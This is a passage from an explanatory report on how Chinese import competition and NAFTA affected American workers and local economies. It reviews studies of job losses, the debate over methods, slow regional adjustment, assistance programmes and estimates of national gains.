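|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age adults with a manufacturing job | −0.60 points | −3.6 points | −0.24 points |
| Working-age adults with any job | −0.77 points | −4.6 points | −0.31 points |
| Working-age adults who are unemployed | +0.22 points | +1.3 points | +0.09 points |
| Working-age adults neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points | +3.3 points | +0.22 points |
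| Average weekly earnings of those with jobs | −0.8% | −4.5% | −0.3% |
| Yearly wage income per working-age adult | −$549 | −$3,296 | −$220 |
| Yearly government benefits per resident | +$58 | +$346 | +$23 |

The employment rows contradict the models' assumption that lost jobs reappear in other industries. Total employment fell by more than manufacturing employment, so other local employers did not make up for the lost jobs. About three-quarters of the people who dropped out of work stopped looking for it, so the unemployment rate shows only a small part of the damage. Employment fell by 1.11 points among adults who had never been to college and by 0.42 points among those who had.

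People did not leave in large numbers either. After adjusting for regional trends, the three economists found no significant effect on a zone's working-age population, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some movement.

Benefit claims rose, but mostly outside Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme designed for workers who lose their jobs to imports. For each $1,000 of exposure, its payments rose by 23 cents per resident, while federal disability insurance payments rose by more than $8. The estimates imply that about one in ten of those who lost employment ended up on disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die.

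Autor and colleagues found that zones that later faced heavy Chinese competition had not been losing manufacturing jobs unusually fast over the 1970s and 1980s as a whole. This is evidence against the possibility that these places were declining anyway and Chinese goods filled the gap. The economists also dropped industries one group at a time, in case a few accounted for the result. The estimate rose from 0.60 to 0.68 without computers and fell to 0.51 without clothing, shoes and textiles. When they subtracted American exports to China from imports, it was 0.45.

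They calculated that Chinese competition removed about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, equal to less than 1 percent of the working-age population. To get this figure, they also assumed that a zone with no exposure lost nothing. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025), by the same three economists, describes the loss as modest for an economy the size of the United States but very large in the places that specialized in what China was learning to make.

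### How one closure spreads through a town

The average manufacturing worker in the study earned about $44,000 a year, so if a furniture plant that employs 500 people closes, the town loses about $22 million a year in pay. Benefits replace only a small part of it.

Laid-off manufacturing workers spend less at the diner, the hairdresser and the car dealer, and some apply for jobs there. Lower sales and more applicants both tend to reduce pay at these businesses. Consistent with this, Autor and colleagues found that average pay outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8 percent per $1,000 of exposure. Average pay inside manufacturing did not fall measurably, perhaps because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first and dropped out of the average. Among adults without any college education, employment fell almost as much outside manufacturing as in it.

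When a furniture plant loses sales to Chinese imports, the mill that sells it boards and the firm that trucks its sofas lose orders too, even though they may not compete with China at all. Autor and colleagues cite American and Australian research that found significant job losses in industries that sell to import-competing ones. Cheap imports could in principle help firms that use them as components, and in Japan this effect was strong enough that zones specialized in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs. The American research found no such gain.

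The loss spreads through house prices to people who never worked at the plant. When fewer households can afford to buy, prices and rents fall. Tenants who keep their jobs benefit a little, but owners lose part of their savings. A laid-off owner who wants to move must sell at a low price and buy at full price elsewhere, which may be one reason so few people left.

Falling sales and property values also reduce what the town can collect in tax, just when more people need help. Leo Feler and Mine Senses, whose research Autor and colleagues summarize, found that import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services in the years to 2007. The town then has to either raise tax rates or cut spending on schools, police or road repairs, and either choice makes it less attractive to new employers.

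Solow's phrase "some small number of people" does not fit this process well, because he was thinking of workers whose jobs moved abroad. The waitress and the homeowner also lost, and no count of layoffs at closed plants includes them.

### NAFTA and the diner worker

The waitress is central to the best-known study of NAFTA's local effects. In *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA*, McLaren and Hakobyan (2010; journal version 2016) used census records of about 10 million workers from 1990 and 2000 to find out whose wages grew more slowly after the agreement.

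They measured exposure with tariffs instead of imports. For each of 543 areas, they averaged the American tariffs on Mexican goods in 1990, giving more weight to industries that employed many local people and to goods that Mexico was good at exporting. The second weight matters because removing a tariff on something Mexico doesn't sell has no effect. The average area's tariff was about 1 percent. Three counties in the north-west corner of Georgia had the highest, at 4.7 percent, and most of the other vulnerable areas were manufacturing districts in the Carolinas and southern Virginia. Washington, D.C., had the lowest, at 0.09 percent.

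In their January 2012 revision, wages of high-school dropouts grew up to 8 percentage points less over the decade in the most vulnerable areas that quickly lost their protection than in areas that had none to lose. A worker's own industry had a larger effect, with dropouts' wages growing up to 16 points less in the most protected industries than those of similar workers in unprotected ones. The two effects add up, so a shoe worker in a town that depended on shoemaking fared worst. College graduates' losses were negligible.

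When McLaren and Hakobyan repeated the analysis with service workers only, the local effect was almost the same. The wages of a dropout who waited tables in a South Carolina clothing town fell behind those of one who waited tables in a Maryland suburb, although neither competed with workers in Mexico. In a later paper, *NAFTA and the Gender Wage Gap*, the two economists found that wage growth slowed more for married women in blue-collar jobs than for other groups, according to a summary by the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre.

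The local results deserve more caution than the China ones. Eight points of wage growth is a lot to lose from removing a tariff below 5 percent. An earlier draft, *Looking for Local Labor-Market Effects of the NAFTA* (2011), reported only modest local effects, and the local effect grew after the two economists adjusted for what Mexico was good at exporting. That adjustment makes sense, but a result that depends on it is less secure. When they replaced tariffs with the growth in Mexico's share of American imports, the local effect shrank to less than 2 points even in the most affected area. The industry effect remained in every version. They also found almost no local effect on unemployment, though they could not follow individual workers from one census to the next.

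The effects of trade with Mexico are also hard to separate from those of trade with China. When McLaren and Hakobyan added Chinese imports to their analysis, their results barely changed. But Autor and colleagues, using data to 2007, concluded that they could not tell the two effects apart, because the zones they predicted to be exposed to trade with Mexico were largely the same ones they predicted for China.

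In 2018, Hakobyan and McLaren reported in *Local-Labor-Market Effects of NAFTA* that blue-collar wages also grew more slowly in places that gained easier access to Mexican customers when Mexico removed its tariffs on American goods. Workers in these places should have benefited. Either NAFTA hurt them in some way that tariffs do not capture, or the measure partly reflects other problems in industrial towns.

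### Does the method hold up?

Statisticians call the exposure formula a shift-share design because it combines national shifts (here, the growth of imports in each industry) with local shares of employment. *The China Syndrome* made it very popular, and several groups of econometricians have since examined it in detail.

In *Shift-Share Designs*, Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018) took the real changes in employment in the 722 zones between 2000 and 2007 and replaced the growth of imports in each industry with a random number, repeating this 30,000 times. Because the random numbers could not have affected employment, a sound test at the usual 5 percent level should report an effect in about 5 percent of the runs. The standard tests reported an effect in 38 to 49 percent of runs for the overall employment rate, and in up to 55 percent for manufacturing employment.

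The 722 zones are not independent of one another. A furniture town in North Carolina and a furniture town in Mississippi face the same Chinese competition, but they also share the furniture industry's other troubles, such as a slump in house building. The usual formulas for margins of error treat them as almost independent. Adão and colleagues derived a correction, which widened the margins of error on the China estimates by between 23 and 66 percent. The estimates did not change and remained statistically significant. If the largest widening applied to the main estimate of 0.60, the plausible range would run from about 0.27 to 0.92. For the furniture town, this would mean a loss of between 660 and 2,200 manufacturing jobs.

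*Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) examines when the estimate measures cause and effect. The estimate can do so even though towns differ, as long as the import shocks hit industries more or less at random once the analysis accounts for known differences between those industries.

After 2000, American manufacturing as a whole did worse than before, for several reasons, and imports from China grew faster. A zone with a lot of manufacturing was therefore highly exposed to these imports in the same years that factories everywhere were struggling. The 2013 study adjusted for each zone's manufacturing share but assumed that this share had the same effect in both periods. When Borusyak and colleagues let the effect differ between periods, the estimated job loss fell by about half but was still statistically significant. This correction seems fair,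 and it makes 700 jobs a better guess for the furniture town than 1,430.

The use of other rich countries' imports has also drawn criticism. If Germans and Americans both start buying more phones, Chinese sales to Germany no longer reflect only changes in China. Fischer, Herkenhoff and Saur, in *Identifying Chinese Supply Shocks*, reported patterns that conflict with the 2013 study's assumption on this point. But when they isolated China's own improvement in a different way, they found essentially the same local effects.

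De Chaisemartin and Lei (2021), in *More Robust Estimators for Instrumental-Variable Panel Designs*, raised the most damaging objection. The 2013 method produces one number for all zones, but $1,000 of exposure probably has different effects in different places. A textile mill may close, while an electronics firm in San Jose may keep its engineers and move only its assembly lines. The single number may not be a true average of these effects, because the method can give some zones a negative weight. Suppose two zones both gain from imports, one by 1 point and the other by 4, and the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. The result is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5, a loss, even though both zones gained.

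De Chaisemartin and Lei found that many of the weights in the 2013 study were negative. Using their own estimator, which allows effects to vary between zones, they found a small, statistically insignificant effect on manufacturing employment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, has gone further and argued that Chinese competition may have eliminated far fewer manufacturing jobs than people believe, or even added some.

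However, an insignificant estimate is weak evidence that nothing happened, and there is other evidence of local job losses. Pierce and Schott's comparison of industries, which uses neither commuting zones nor other countries' imports, also points to job losses. According to Autor and colleagues, researchers have found losses in exposed regions of Germany, Norway, Spain, France, Italy and Britain, though most used a similar design to this regression and so share some of its weaknesses. It is fairly certain that exposure to imports reduced employment, but much less certain by how much, so 0.3 points of manufacturing employment per $1,000 of exposure is a safer figure to use than 0.6.

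## How slowly workers and towns adjusted, and what help they got

Local job losses do much less harm if they end quickly, and in the 1990s economists had respectable evidence that they would. The best-known study found that American states recovered from a slump within about seven years, mainly because people moved away. But after the China shock, workers in the exposed places became less likely to leave, and the share of adults with jobs there was still low in 2019.

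### Where the expectation came from

Unemployment in Massachusetts rose from 3.2 percent in 1987 to 9.0 percent in 1991. In *Regional Evolutions*, Blanchard and Katz (1992) used data from every state over the previous 40 years to study how long a state in that position takes to return to normal.

They measured each state against the national average, so that recessions affecting the whole country dropped out. They treated an unexpected fall in a state's employment as a fall in employers' demand for workers, and traced what usually came next. To work out migration, they relied on a simple identity:

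employment = working-age population × share of that population in the labour force × share of the labour force with a job

The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. If employment is still down, but the share of the labour force with jobs and the share of the population in the labour force are both back to normal, the population must be smaller than it would have been. Blanchard and Katz inferred migration this way, without counting anyone who moved.

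Blanchard and Katz's estimates imply that within a year of a state losing 100 jobs, about 30 more people are unemployed, 5 more are out of the labour force and 65 fewer live in the state. Employment keeps falling for a few years and never catches up. After an initial fall of 1 percent, it settles about 1.3 percent below its old path. Wages also fall for several years, but not by enough to attract employers to replace all the lost jobs. Unemployment and participation do return to normal after five to seven years, which Blanchard and Katz concluded happens "because workers leave the state". By then, migration accounts for the entire loss.

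Applying this to trade was reasonable. A worker who loses a job to imports is in much the same position as one who loses it to a cut in military spending, and Blanchard and Katz had checked that cuts in defence contracts fitted the pattern. They also got similar results when they predicted each state's employment from its mix of industries and each industry's national growth, which is close to how later researchers measured import exposure.

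In *The China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016) report that by about 2000 most economists believed, as their trade models assumed, that workers who lost jobs to imports could readily move to other regions. They say this is not a straw man, and cite as one example a 2013 book co-written by Robert Lawrence, one of the two people named at the top of the 2000 letter on China.

There were already reasons for doubt. A state's average can return to normal while one of its towns does not. Timothy Bartik's 1991 study of metropolitan areas, rather than states, found that job losses had a small but lasting effect on unemployment. Blanchard and Katz called this implausible, because states with slow job growth did not in general have higher unemployment. But they conceded in a footnote that some older workers might leave the labour force for good after a slump. The state's participation rate would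 still recover, because within seven years those people would have retired anyway.

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25 percent less than expected six years later. In 2000, John Bound and Harry Holzer reported that less-educated workers were unlikely to move away after a local downturn. So by the time Congress voted on PNTR, there was published evidence that the people most likely to lose from trade were also the least likely to move.

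### Two decades in the exposed places

*The China Syndrome* covered the years to 2007, when imports from China were still rising fast, so it could not show whether places were slow to recover or were still taking new losses. Imports then levelled off, which made a better test possible. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, report that China supplied 23.4 percent of American manufacturing imports in 2010 and 23.6 percent in 2018. They followed the same 722 commuting zones to 2019.

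Manufacturing employment in the exposed zones kept falling until about 2015 and had regained very little by 2019. Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition lowered the share of working-age adults with a manufacturing job by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 percent of the total fall over the period. The share with any job fell 86 percent as much, so other employers replaced only a small part of the lost factory jobs. The 86 percent is the midpoint between 97 percent, from data that count jobs, and 74 percent, from household surveys that count people with jobs.

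The size of these losses is open to the same doubts as the earlier estimates, since the method is nearly the same. The lack of recovery is less doubtful, because a rebound would still show up even if an error inflated the estimated effect in every year.

Among the zones exposed to trade with China, those with many college graduates eventually gained more jobs than they lost, while the losses lasted in those with few. Of the 38 zones with the largest predicted falls in employment, 33 had a college-educated share below 20 percent. Recovery can be slow after other shocks too. In regions that depended on coal mining, employment rates were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

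A study of places can't show what happened to the people who lived there, because the residents change. For *Places versus people*, Autor and four colleagues therefore linked the earnings records that employers file for unemployment insurance with census and tax records. The data cover nearly all private-sector employees in 43 states from 2000 to 2019 and follow each person from job to job, so the researchers could see whether a hospital's new clerk had once worked at the furniture plant.

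In places with above-average exposure, the number of jobs began to grow quickly after 2010 and, relative to less exposed places, rose above its old level. Factory jobs continued to disappear, but hospitals, doctors' offices, schools, shops and restaurants added more jobs than the factories lost. The table shows the estimates for a place whose exposure was one standard deviation above the average, which would make it more exposed than about five places in six if exposure followed a bell curve.

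| Compared with a place of average exposure | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age adults with a job | −1.4 points | −1.0 point |

The last two rows can both be true because they have different denominators. For example, a town might have 100,000 working-age adults, 75,000 of them with jobs. If it gains 2,100 jobs while its working-age population grows to about 104,200, the number of jobs rises to 77,100 but the employment rate falls from 75 to 74 percent.

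Places exposed to Chinese imports regained the jobs they had lost, but their populations grew, so their employment rates did not recover. Blanchard and Katz had found almost the reverse in the states they studied, where employment rates recovered because the population shrank, even though the lost jobs never came back.

The two studies of the China shock differ on that population growth, however. The 2021 paper found that exposure slightly reduced the working-age population, but not by a statistically significant amount. The 2025 chapter found that it rose by about 5 percent, or 3 percent after a correction for earlier population trends. The chapter adjusts for fewer local characteristics and leaves out Silicon Valley, which may explain part of the difference. A rebound in jobs depends heavily on population, so it is less certain than the loss of manufacturing jobs, which both studies found.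 Both also found a lower employment rate in 2019, though the chapter's estimate is not statistically significant.

### Why fewer people left

Autor and colleagues found that workers in places exposed to import competition became less likely to take a job in another commuting zone. The effect appeared within two years and was still there, though weaker, in 2019. Standard theory predicts the opposite, that people leave a place when its employers do badly.

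Exposure reduced migration into these places from elsewhere in the country about twice as much as it reduced migration out of them. The movement of existing workers between zones therefore lowered employment in exposed places slightly on its own, as Blanchard and Katz would have predicted. Their method could not distinguish people who leave from people who never come, since both shrink the population. The difference matters a great deal to a laid-off worker. If newcomers stay away, he faces less competition for the remaining local jobs, but he hasn't found a better one in another city.

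Autor and colleagues offer several possible reasons why people stayed, without choosing between them. Moving costs money, which the newly unemployed lack, and takes them away from relatives and friends who might help with childcare or a loan. Government benefits and falling rents make it easier to stay. The places where a furniture worker would look for work may have been losing factories too.

The overall figure also combines groups that behaved differently. White workers became less likely to leave, while Black, Hispanic and Asian workers, taken together, became more likely to. College graduates moved both in and out more, while people without degrees moved in and out less. In the 2021 paper, the native-born adults who left in measurable numbers were aged 25 to 39. There had also been hope that immigrants would speed up the adjustment, because they move more readily than natives. *Trading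 Places* found that the number of immigrants in exposed places fell by a larger proportion than the number of natives, but that this contributed little to the adjustment.

Most of the new jobs went to newcomers to the workforce. Some had been under 18 in 2000, and others were immigrants who got their first recorded American job in an exposed place. They were more likely than existing workers to be women, Hispanic, foreign-born or college-educated. The new jobs were worse on average than the old ones. About 62 percent of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third of the national pay range for 2000, and only 6 percent was in the top third.

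Very few factory workers moved into other local industries, and those moves account for only 14 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment. The largest part of the fall, 56 percent, came from young people not taking the factory jobs they might once have taken.

Even employers that adapted well often did so without their old workers. Trade shifted jobs from manufacturing to services between 1997 and 2007, and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2024) found that about 40 percent of this shift took place within the same firms. A company might close a factory in one region and expand its service operations in another. Few of the factory workers moved to the new offices, although the change looks like smooth adjustment in national statistics.

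### What the original workers lost

*Places versus people* also follows the people who had manufacturing jobs in 2000, wherever they went. For those who started in places where exposure to import competition was one standard deviation above average, the employment rate was almost 1 percentage point lower by 2010, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to have a local job outside manufacturing, and less likely to have a local manufacturing job or any job in another commuting zone.

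Job quality did not recover in the same way. Workers who began in the middle third of earnings became less likely to rise into the top third and more likely to fall into the bottom third. This happened even to some who kept factory jobs in the same place. Autor and colleagues conclude that the original workers never fully recovered their lost earnings.

An earlier study, *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, 2014), measured such losses by using Social Security records to follow workers from 1992 to 2007. It classified them by their industry in 1991, before most of the imports arrived, so that workers who later left a shrinking industry still counted as exposed. Over the 16 years, manufacturing workers at the 75th percentile of exposure earned less in total than those at the 25th. The difference was 46 percent of one year's initial pay, or about $20,000 on a salary of $44,000.

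This figure averages everyone who started in an exposed industry, including those who never lost a job, so the people who did lose one probably lost far more. Low-paid workers did worst. They tended to move from one factory to another and face Chinese competition again, while better-paid workers more often left manufacturing and lost little.

Lifetime earnings take much longer to recover than wages do. Suppose a machinist earning $44,000 a year loses her job when her plant closes. She is out of work for a year, earns $35,000 a year for the next four, and then returns to $44,000. Her pay has recovered after five years, but she has lost $80,000 in earnings. She makes that up only if she later earns more than she would have without the layoff, and if she was 50 when the plant closed, she has few working years left to do so.

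Whether adjustment looks complete therefore depends on the measure. In the 2025 data, an exposed town could look recovered by 2019 if judged by its number of jobs, but the gap in the share of adults in work had narrowed only a little since 2010. The original workers had not regained what they lost, and those who had since retired or died no longer could.

The economists who expected a quick recovery rarely said which of these they meant. An ordinary listener would have thought Arnold's "temporarily", for instance, was about the workers, and on that reading it was too optimistic.

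### Losses that grew in Brazil

Imports from China were level after 2010, but American local economies were still adjusting to an increase that had lasted almost two decades. The effects of adjustment are easier to see in Brazil, where the government cut the average tariff from about 31 percent to about 13 percent between 1990 and 1995 and then largely stopped. Under standard theory, the gap between the regions that lost the most tariff protection and the rest should have narrowed from then on.

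In *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017), Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak followed Brazil's local labour markets until 2010. They found that the effect of tariff cuts on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. In regions that faced larger cuts, employment in formal jobs, those registered with the government, also kept falling relative to other regions.

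In Dix-Carneiro and Kovak's explanation, a factory owner who faces new foreign competition keeps using a working loom but doesn't replace it when it wears out, and he builds his next plant somewhere else. Demand for local workers therefore keeps falling for as long as the old equipment lasts. Each closure also takes away customers, suppliers and skilled workers that had made the region attractive to other firms. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that too few workers moved away to offset the fall in demand.

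Brazil differs from the United States in that many workers who lose a formal job take an unregistered one. The earnings data miss these jobs, so the figures overstate how many people ended up without work. But Autor and colleagues cite an early version of the research for a point that applies to both countries, which is that places may fail to recover even after the shock is over. If a forecaster measures the damage after ten years and assumes that recovery will follow, the damage could instead keep growing.

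### How much help the losers got

Potential compensation requires only that the winners could pay the losers, but American trade policy also promised that the government would pay something. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 and added a special version for NAFTA in the law that put the agreement into effect. In 2002, a few months after China joined the WTO, Congress enlarged the programme and merged the two.

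To get this help, a group of workers, or their union or employer, first had to petition the US Department of Labor. An investigator then decided whether imports, or a move of production abroad, had contributed to the layoffs. If so, each worker could apply for paid retraining, an allowance towards job-search or moving costs, and income support. The income support could last for more than two years but usually depended on enrolling in training by a deadline. Many of those who qualified never enrolled.

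These rules suited a worker whose plant had visibly lost its orders to a foreign competitor. From 2002 they also covered some employees of the plant's suppliers. They did not cover a waitress whose customers had worked at the plant.

The programme's budget was small, at about $634 million in the 2021 fiscal year, or less than $2 for each American. The department certified roughly 107,000 workers that year. That works out to about $5,900 per worker, though some of the money went to workers it had certified earlier. The programme's authority to certify new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022, and Congress had not restored it three years later.

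Other benefits provided more help than Trade Adjustment Assistance, but mostly through programs created for other purposes. *The China Syndrome* found that each $1,000 of import exposure came with $58 per resident in extra benefits. About $18 of that was medical benefits, $10 was Social Security retirement pensions and only about $3 was unemployment insurance. Trade Adjustment Assistance made up 0.4 percent of the increase.

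The matching loss of wage income was $549 per working-age adult, or about $360 per resident, since roughly two-thirds of residents are of working age. Benefits therefore replaced about a sixth of that loss. Autor and colleagues found that in 2019 benefits were still higher in exposed places, mainly through Social Security and Medicare (public health insurance for older and disabled people), but still offset very little of the lost income.

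For some years the evidence suggested that retraining doesn't work, but that evidence may have been misleading. In *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet (2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, and found that the participants were earning less four years later. People who enrol in a long course may do so because they have poor prospects without it, so their lower earnings may reflect those prospects rather than an effect of the course.

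Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved many more than others, so groups of workers with equally good cases could get different decisions by luck. Hyman used these differences to estimate the programme's effect in census records of about 300,000 workers. Workers whose petitions were approved gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years their total earnings were about $50,000 higher than if they had been refused.

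Training raised these workers' yearly pay for several years, but the advantage had disappeared by the tenth. The estimate also applies only to borderline applications, where approval depended on the investigator. Still, $50,000 is a lot for a worker who has lost a factory job. Hyman also found that in the hardest-hit regions, approved workers were more likely to change industry and to move to places with better opportunities. With more help, some of the people who stayed put after the China shock might have moved.

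The 2002 reform also introduced wage insurance for older workers. If a laid-off worker aged 50 or over took a new job that paid less, the government made up half the difference for two years, up to a total of $10,000. A machinist whose annual pay fell from $44,000 to $34,000 would get $5,000 a year. The payment gives workers a reason to accept a lower-paid job sooner, whereas unemployment insurance stops as soon as they start work.

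Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with people who were slightly too young. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The economists calculated that the scheme paid for itself, since people in work pay taxes and claim fewer benefits.

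Both studies measure what happened when a small number of people got help. In a town where hundreds of workers are competing for a few jobs, some who get one through a course or a subsidy will have taken it from somebody else, so a much larger programme might do less good per person. Still, the government had at least two measures that seem to have worked, and it offered them to few people.

In an interview about *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Hanson also proposed help for whole areas: larger unemployment payments or wage subsidies in hard-hit labour markets, training designed for the region, and advice for its remaining employers. There is little research on whether such policies repair the damage from trade. They would also reach different people than wage insurance does. A worker who moves can keep her wage insurance, but a subsidy that brings new employers to her old town might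 mainly benefit the young people and immigrants who took most of the new jobs after 2010.

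## Whether the national gains arrived

Lasting losses in furniture towns don't by themselves prove the economists of 2000 wrong. Solow had said that some people would be hurt, and his case depended on the total gain being far larger than the total loss. Most later estimates find that the United States as a whole gained a little from trade with China, but these estimates come mostly from models, because the studies that measured local damage cannot produce a national figure.

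### Why comparing towns gives no total

Suppose Milltown makes furniture and Banktown makes nothing that China exports. After a decade of rising imports, the share of adults with a job has fallen by 3 percentage points in Milltown relative to Banktown. A comparison of places can measure only this gap, which could have come from very different changes in the two towns' employment.

| Effect of trade with China on both towns alike | Milltown | Banktown | Total change in jobs |
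|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper goods leave people with more to spend, which adds 1 point | −2 points | +1 point | −100 |
| None | −3 points | 0 | −300 |
| Laid-off workers buy less from everyone, which subtracts 1 point | −4 points | −1 point | −500 |

Any effect that the towns share cancels out when a researcher subtracts one town's result from the other's. Jobs that move between towns cause a further error. If a firm closes a workshop with 100 jobs in Milltown and opens an identical one in Banktown, the country has lost no jobs, but the gap between the towns has grown by 200.

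Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, point out that turning such a gap into a total requires an estimate of the effect in one particular place. Autor, Dorn and Hanson based their national figure in *The China Syndrome* on the assumption in the middle row of the table. That is a reasonable guess, but they could not test it with their data.

### Two million jobs

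According to the best-known national estimate, the US lost between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs to growing competition from China from 1999 to 2011 (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016, *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*).

They first compared 392 manufacturing industries nationwide. Industries that faced more Chinese competition lost more jobs, and the difference implied a direct loss of 560,000 jobs, about a tenth of the fall in manufacturing employment over those years. They then added job losses among the suppliers of the industries under pressure, and among those suppliers' own suppliers, which raised the total to 1.98 million, with 985,000 in manufacturing and 994,000 elsewhere.

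The higher figure, 2.37 million, comes from a separate comparison of commuting zones. This method can detect job losses at local businesses, such as a diner that loses customers, and new jobs in local industries that don't compete with China. Acemoglu and colleagues expected to find such new jobs but found almost none.

Each figure is the difference between actual employment in 2011 and what employment would have been that year if Chinese competition had stopped growing in 1999, so it includes jobs that employers never created as well as layoffs. Both figures leave out American exports to China, which were about a fifth the size of the imports, and anything that affected all industries or all places equally. The estimates also vary a good deal with the method used. When Acemoglu and colleagues allowed ten broad groups of manufacturing industries to follow different trends, the estimate of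 1.98 million fell to 1.27 million.

It isn't obvious whether the omissions make the figures too high or too low. Acemoglu and colleagues called their industry estimate a conservative lower bound. They reasoned that if lost spending cancels out new jobs within a town, it probably does in the whole country too. But Autor himself has called 2 million an "upper bound" and about half that number more likely, according to an article by the trade lawyer Scott Lincicome for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank.

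The argument for a lower bound seems weaker the more national policy responds to local slumps. If demand falls in Milltown, the Federal Reserve may cut interest rates, which helps builders in Banktown as well. A comparison of the two towns would miss that help.

### Jobs that appeared elsewhere

Robert Feenstra and Akira Sasahara (2017) counted exports too. They used a table of what each country's industries buy from each other to estimate how many American workers U.S. exports required and how many imports replaced. By their count, growth in goods exports between 1995 and 2011 added demand for 3.7 million workers, while goods imports from China removed demand for 2.0 million.

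The apparent net gain of 1.7 million jobs comes from comparing exports to the whole world with imports from China alone. Most of those exports would have happened without any trade with China. When Feenstra and Sasahara counted goods imports from every country, the net effect of goods trade on jobs was negative.

*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) used confidential census records of what each workplace does and which firm owns it. It found that between 1997 and 2007, commuting zones with more Chinese competition lost more factory jobs but gained more service jobs. The effect on total employment was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

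Part of the decline in manufacturing jobs was reclassification. About 40 percent of the decline came from workplaces that stayed open but switched their main activity from manufacturing to something like research, management or wholesale trade. If a plant stops making lamps but still designs them, all its remaining staff move from manufacturing to services in the statistics. These workplaces did cut some jobs, but by no means all of them.

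The gains were very uneven. New service jobs clearly outnumbered lost factory jobs in places with many college graduates, but barely made up for them in places with few graduates and a lot of manufacturing, including much of the South and Midwest.

Autor and his co-authors used much the same method and found no such offset. Bloom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own choices to use a newer system of industry codes, measure imports against the size of the American market instead of the number of workers, and start in 1997 instead of 2000. They say that none of these choices is necessarily right or wrong. If so, it is still unclear whether exposed places lost jobs overall before 2007, though they clearly lost factory jobs.

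In *The Real Story of the 'China Shock'*, a Wall Street Journal article, James Heckman and Hanming Fang (2025) go further and argue that job gains in other regions mostly balanced the local losses. They cite recent research, apparently the study by Bloom and colleagues. But that study also compares places, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot account for links between local labour markets, so it cannot show that a job lost in Ohio reappeared in Seattle.

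Heckman and Fang also report that, when researchers count the firms that buy Chinese parts, trade with China raised employment in exposed regions by an average of 1.27 percent. That result depends on cheap parts creating many jobs at the firms that use them. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for the same effect, and their estimates were positive in some versions and negative in others.

The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from no net job loss to a net loss of about two million jobs. Even two million is less than 2 percent of American employment, so the economists who expected little effect on the total number of jobs were roughly right.

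### How much better off Americans were

The economists of 2000 had mainly promised higher living standards, which can rise or fall even if the number of jobs stays the same. To estimate living standards, researchers used general equilibrium models again, though much better ones than the trade commission had in 1999.

Caliendo and two colleagues divided the US into 50 states and 22 sectors, which gave them more than a thousand labour markets, such as furniture-making in North Carolina. Workers in the model decide every quarter whether to work and whether to move to another industry or state, and moving is costly. The economists chose a path for Chinese productivity to reproduce the import growth that *The China Syndrome* attributed to China using its eight-country method. They then simulated the years from 2000 again with Chinese productivity held constant and compared the two simulations.

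"Trade and Labor Market Dynamics" (2019) found that China's growth was worth as much to American households as a 0.2 percent increase in consumption. Americans consumed about $9.7 trillion in 2007, so the gain comes to about $19 billion a year, or $65 a person. Manufacturing lost about 550,000 jobs, while construction and services grew because their materials became cheaper.

In the long run, only about 4 percent of the labour markets lost, and the worst-hit lost about 0.8 percent. In the short run, however, real wages fell in about 47 percent of the markets. Real wages in manufacturing kept falling until 2007 because workers could not move right away.

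The model probably understates how much the losers lost. It assumes that people know in advance how their industry will fare, so a furniture worker in 2000 can already plan to leave. It also assumes that anyone without a job has chosen not to work at the wages on offer. And an average for a whole state's furniture industry can obscure much larger losses in a single town.

The total is also sensitive to revisions in the model. An earlier draft, *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics* (2015), used the same numbers of countries, states and sectors but put the long-run gain at 6.7 percent, more than thirty times the final 0.2 percent. It put the loss of factory jobs at about a million. Given such a large change between drafts, the final figure is not reliable to the nearest tenth of a percentage point.

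*Slicing the Pie* (Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi, 2023) found a similar pattern using a different model. It treated each commuting zone as a group of workers with different skills, so that some lose a lot by leaving their industry and others very little. The paper estimated these losses from changes in average earnings in zones where Chinese competition had reduced factory employment. Average welfare rose, but some zones lost up to four times the average gain. If the average gain was also around 0.2 percent, the worst loss would be about 0.8 percent, the same as in the other model.

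Galle and colleagues then gave more weight to losses that fall on poorer groups, and the total barely changed. This addresses part of the complaint that potential compensation counts a dollar the same for rich and poor. But each group is a whole commuting zone, so the adjustment captures little of the difference between a machinist and a dentist who live in the same town.

### Cheaper goods

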